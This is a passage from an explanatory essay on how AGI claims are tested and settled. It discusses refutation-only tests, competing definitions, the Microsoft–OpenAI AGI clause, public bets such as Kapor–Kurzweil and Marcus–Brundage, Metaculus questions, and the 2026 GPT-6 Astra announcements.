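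Probability theory offers a more general check on sceptics. In the earlier example, a system with a 20% chance of being general has a 42% chance of passing the first test and a 58% chance of failing it. A pass raises the probability to 43%, and a failure lowers it to about 3%. Weighted by their chances, these two results have to average out at the starting point:

$$0.42 \times 43\% + 0.58 \times 3.4\% \approx 20\%$$

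A sceptic who treats a failure as important evidence against AGI must also treat a pass as some evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how surprising the pass was, so someone who expected a system to fail but gives its pass no weight is inconsistent. Enthusiasts who count every pass as evidence and explain away every failure are inconsistent too.

#### Tests that can only refute

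Another way to stop people from overinterpreting a pass is to build tests that can only rule systems out. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve requirements that any generally intelligent system is supposed to meet, with one test for each. The system receives a stream of ten-bit signals and has to learn to predict the next one. The signals have no meaning, so knowledge from earlier training is much less useful.

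Under this proposal, a system that fails any of the twelve tests isn't an AGI. Passing all twelve doesn't show that a system is one, because the tests are public and an engineer could build a program around them. A pass is evidence of AGI only if the developers didn't know the tests, and nobody has reported such a pass.

This is clear, but failing the test shows that a system lacks general intelligence only if the requirements are necessary for it, and Šprogar presents them as a hypothesis. One requirement is that every copy of the system starts in the same state, and another is that the same inputs always leave it in the same state. No two people start out identical, and a noisy human brain probably doesn't meet the second requirement. If people fail the test, passing it can't be necessary for general intelligence.

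Morris and colleagues' way of refuting a claim of AGI is safer, because a task that people can typically do and the system can't is a gap whichever theory of the brain turns out to be right. Their method still leaves open whether one gap is enough to deny that the system is an AGI.

### The same method, opposite verdicts

Staging the evidence doesn't remove disagreements about what AGI is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under definitions based on performance. It failed under the approaches of Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet, and remained undecided under economic definitions because there was too little evidence about jobs. One person chose the definitions and did all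 the scoring, so others might judge some cases differently. The paper also recommends checking who wrote a definition, who profits from it and who may revise it. The power to revise matters more when judgement is continuing, since somebody has to decide when new evidence overturns the verdict.

People who use the staged method can still reach opposite conclusions. Chen and colleagues and ARC Prize both compare machines with people and treat a single result as inconclusive. In early 2026, looking at models of the same generation, Chen and colleagues concluded that AGI had arrived, while ARC Prize concluded that it hadn't.

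Chen and colleagues disagree with ARC Prize about learning. ARC Prize's definition requires a machine to learn as efficiently as people do, but Chen and colleagues think efficiency matters less. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they write that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that the gap between a child's experience and a model's training data is far larger than the gap between those two players. The disagreement about learning explains only part of the difference between Chen and colleagues and ARC Prize, because ARC Prize didn't call Astra an AGI even when it used fewer actions than people on ARC-AGI-3.

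More importantly, the argument for staged judgement leaves out a disputed premise: *a system isn't generally intelligent if it can't do some kind of task that ordinary people find easy*. Chollet's criterion depends on this premise. Chen and colleagues reject it because no person can do everything either, and they don't think machines need the same mix of abilities as people to be generally intelligent. If the premise is true, one such gap is enough to rule out general intelligence, however many olympiad medals a system has won. Otherwise, Chen and colleagues could keep their verdict even if ARC-AGI-4 revealed a new gap.

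In another comment on Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that makes it very hard to form new memories. These people can't do something that nearly everyone else finds easy, but Duffy doesn't think this means they lack general intelligence, which suggests that the premise is too strict as it stands. However, most of them learned to speak, work and look after themselves before they became ill, and they couldn't have done so without forming lasting memories. A language model gets its abilities from training and may never need to learn in the same way while it is in use. Whether its poor memory is a disability or a lack of general intelligence depends on whether AGI means having a broad range of abilities or being able to keep acquiring them.

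## What happens when a contract, a bet or a company needs a yes or no?

Researchers can leave the question of AGI open for years, but the parties to a contract or bet eventually need an answer. From 2019 to 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. People who bet on AGI or forecast it have also had to write down what would count. They have either replaced AGI with something easier to check or left the decision to judges, and some of the substitutes now look like poor tests of AGI.

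### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. At first, OpenAI was responsible for declaring that it had achieved AGI.

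OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it gives no way to measure this. OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposite interests, since declaring that AGI had been achieved would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

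This is a poor test of general intelligence. Apple has made far more than $100 billion from phones, while a highly intelligent machine might never earn that much if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. It made more sense as a contract term, because it protected the investors' returns. But the reported wording was about the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would have had to forecast them, which left room for argument.

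In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on the verdict:

| Term | Effect if the panel verified AGI |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | They would end |
| Exclusive access to OpenAI's models for outside developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | It would end |
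| Sharing of revenue between the companies | It would end |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | They would end, unless they had already expired after 2030 |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | It would continue until 2032 and cover models made after AGI |

The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or what standard they would apply. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process hadn't changed, and neither company appears to have published the panel's criteria. The choice of members could have decided the outcome, because at about that time Chen and colleagues were arguing that AGI had arrived, while ARC Prize was arguing that it hadn't.

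The panel never had to choose. On 27 April 2026, the companies announced that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

### A bet on the Turing test

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Their conditions are much stricter than those of any experiment described so far. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates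 by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

With only three judges, luck matters. If a computer has an independent chance q of convincing each judge, its chance of convincing at least two is

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

If a computer has a 30% chance of convincing each of three judges, and the judges decide independently, it has a 22% chance of convincing at least two of them. Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test*, the organisers may have to run two sessions before the final one in 2029. Over three sessions, the computer would have a 52% chance of convincing at least two judges in the same session at least once, though the ranking requirement would make a full pass less likely.

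Language models' successes in Jones and Bergen's much shorter games don't settle the bet. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance at 85% that an AI would pass under the bet's rules before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

Detailed rules have already been useful once. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil could have tried to claim victory. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he instead posted a transcript of his own chat with the chatbot and found it lacking.

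### Four conditions at once

Metaculus also has a question about when the first general AI will appear, which Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020. It requires a single unified system that can do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, and with images and audio as well as text
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, when given suitable robotic hardware
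- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a well-known set of multiple-choice exam questions
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

No system is known to have met all four by December 2026. The exam questions and programming problems are now the easy part, because leading models do research mathematics and write large programs. The model car is harder because it requires a robot.

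The question resolves only when a system has met all four conditions, so it gives a later date than any one of them would alone. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met by a certain year, the chance of all four being met by then would be 41%. In October 2025 the forecast date was October 2033, and by March 2026 it had moved to September 2032, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. The forecast may reflect progress in robotics more than progress in thinking. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out motor skills, AGI could arrive years earlier.

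The question may also be too easy because a rigid system might meet all the conditions without being able to develop new abilities for itself, a possibility raised in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* Traders there put the chance that the question will prove too weak at 76%, though only a handful took part.

Metaculus's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, is more outdated. One condition is a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by a system with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. That limit was a sensible protection against contamination when Metaculus users wrote it. Today's models were trained on much of the internet, so they probably can't meet the limit, although they could easily get the score. Another condition refers to the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest that no longer takes place.

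The same thing can happen to a prize. More than 25 years ago, the Clay Mathematics Institute promised $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that the institute is now struggling to decide whether to pay a mathematician who worked with Claude, because its rules predate modern AI.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and both men agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

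| Task | Level |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers | Ordinary adult |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including things it only implies | Ordinary adult |
| Write engaging obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
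| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient humans |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient humans |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Most proficient humans |
| Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check | Most proficient humans |

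The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. A panel of judges decides whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges can therefore count a task that nobody has attempted. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics so that the result wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

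If the AI systems succeed at eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's. At those odds, a bettor in Brundage's position would break even at a 91% chance of success. An early Metaculus estimate on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance. The odds are only a rough guide to Brundage's confidence, though, because both men promised to donate the same amounts whoever wins, with the winner choosing the charity.

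In September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Some now look close:

**Video games.** Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, but its games are turn-based, and "almost any" video game also includes fast three-dimensional ones.

**Checking proofs.** Zvi (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI has helped to produce a proof of the hypothesis that passed the proof-checking software Lean. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that a system would have to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into formal proofs, using only results that build on existing libraries of such proofs. Nobody seems to have run that test. A system would need a success rate of about 97% per paper to have an even chance of passing.

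**Scientific discovery.** Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the proof required extensive human guidance over several months. If so, the proof doesn't meet the condition of little or no human involvement. Even if an AI found a proof alone, the judges would still have to decide whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as science.

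The bet is a much better test for confirming AGI than for ruling it out. Only six of the tasks are at the level of an ordinary adult or an expert, so a system needs to do at least two harder ones to reach eight. Hardly any person could do that. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* similarly criticizes several of the tasks for looking more like superintelligence than AGI. A system that fails the bet could therefore still be an AGI, although failing to follow a film would be stronger evidence against that than failing to win a Pulitzer.

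Narrower bets are easier to settle. In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt began a discussion that led to a wager about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that he had conceded. Mathematicians roughly agree on the standard for such papers, so he and his opponent didn't need to define intelligence.

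### Two announcements without a test

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release of GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the "AGI era". "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI, writing on X that "AGI has arrived".

The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a pass mark. Huang had named a standard in March, though, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. According to R&D World, he meant an agent that could build an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app's success was brief. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia.

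Both executives have an interest in the claim. Huang's post mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and The Next Web (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Their interest is a reason to want evidence from people who aren't selling the product, though the claim may still be true.

Brockman's statement came a little over four months after OpenAI and Microsoft had removed AGI from their revenue terms, so by September it had no contractual effect on those payments. Money alone doesn't explain the timing, because OpenAI would have gained from a confirmed verdict under the old terms. The announcement didn't trigger any special regulatory step either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that the American review of Astra was voluntary and that Europe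 had no check before release.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared the evidence on Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These included the Turing, coffee, college student and employment tests, as well as the ten tasks from the Marcus–Brundage bet. It concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

Its table lacks some results that one might expect. It cites evidence from earlier GPT models instead of Astra for both the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. On the benchmarks that OpenAI did run, Astra's scores ranged from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench.

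The review also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, presented within days of the announcements, supported them less strongly than it seemed to, because a more capable internal model had found it. Astra had only put the proof into formal language and checked it, so crediting Astra with the discovery treats two systems as one. Metaculus's requirement of a single system and the Marcus–Brundage bet's ban on ten separate ones both guard against this mistake.

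### Using narrower triggers

Many decisions don't need a verdict on AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI settled how long to share revenue by setting an end date and a maximum amount. Their October 2025 agreement had also limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI had declared AGI. A computing limit is easy to check, but it restricts capability less as developers learn to build better models with the same amount of computing.

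Other decisions depend on what a machine can do. A law firm that wants to stop checking every citation needs to know how often a model invents cases. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether a model can break into well-defended networks. Both can test for these things directly, and would learn little from hearing that the model is an AGI.

Financial markets offer a more indirect trigger. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) reports that investors largely ignored Huang's claim and discusses real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) as a measurable sign. If people expected AGI to make them much richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and real rates should rise. But government borrowing and many other things also affect interest rates, and investors can be wrong.

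A narrow trigger can still fail if its wording is loose. Suppose a contract had promised a payment once a model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would have triggered the payment with one harness but not with the other, so the two sides would have ended up in court over which harness counted. The contract would have had to specify the harness, the version of the test, the spending limit, a referee, and an expiry date in case the test became meaningless, as the SAT condition did.

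Some commitments, such as OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, can't be replaced with a date or a benchmark score. The company could still attach particular duties to particular abilities, such as outside testing before it releases a model that can do most office jobs. Those duties would apply even if nobody agreed that the model was an AGI.
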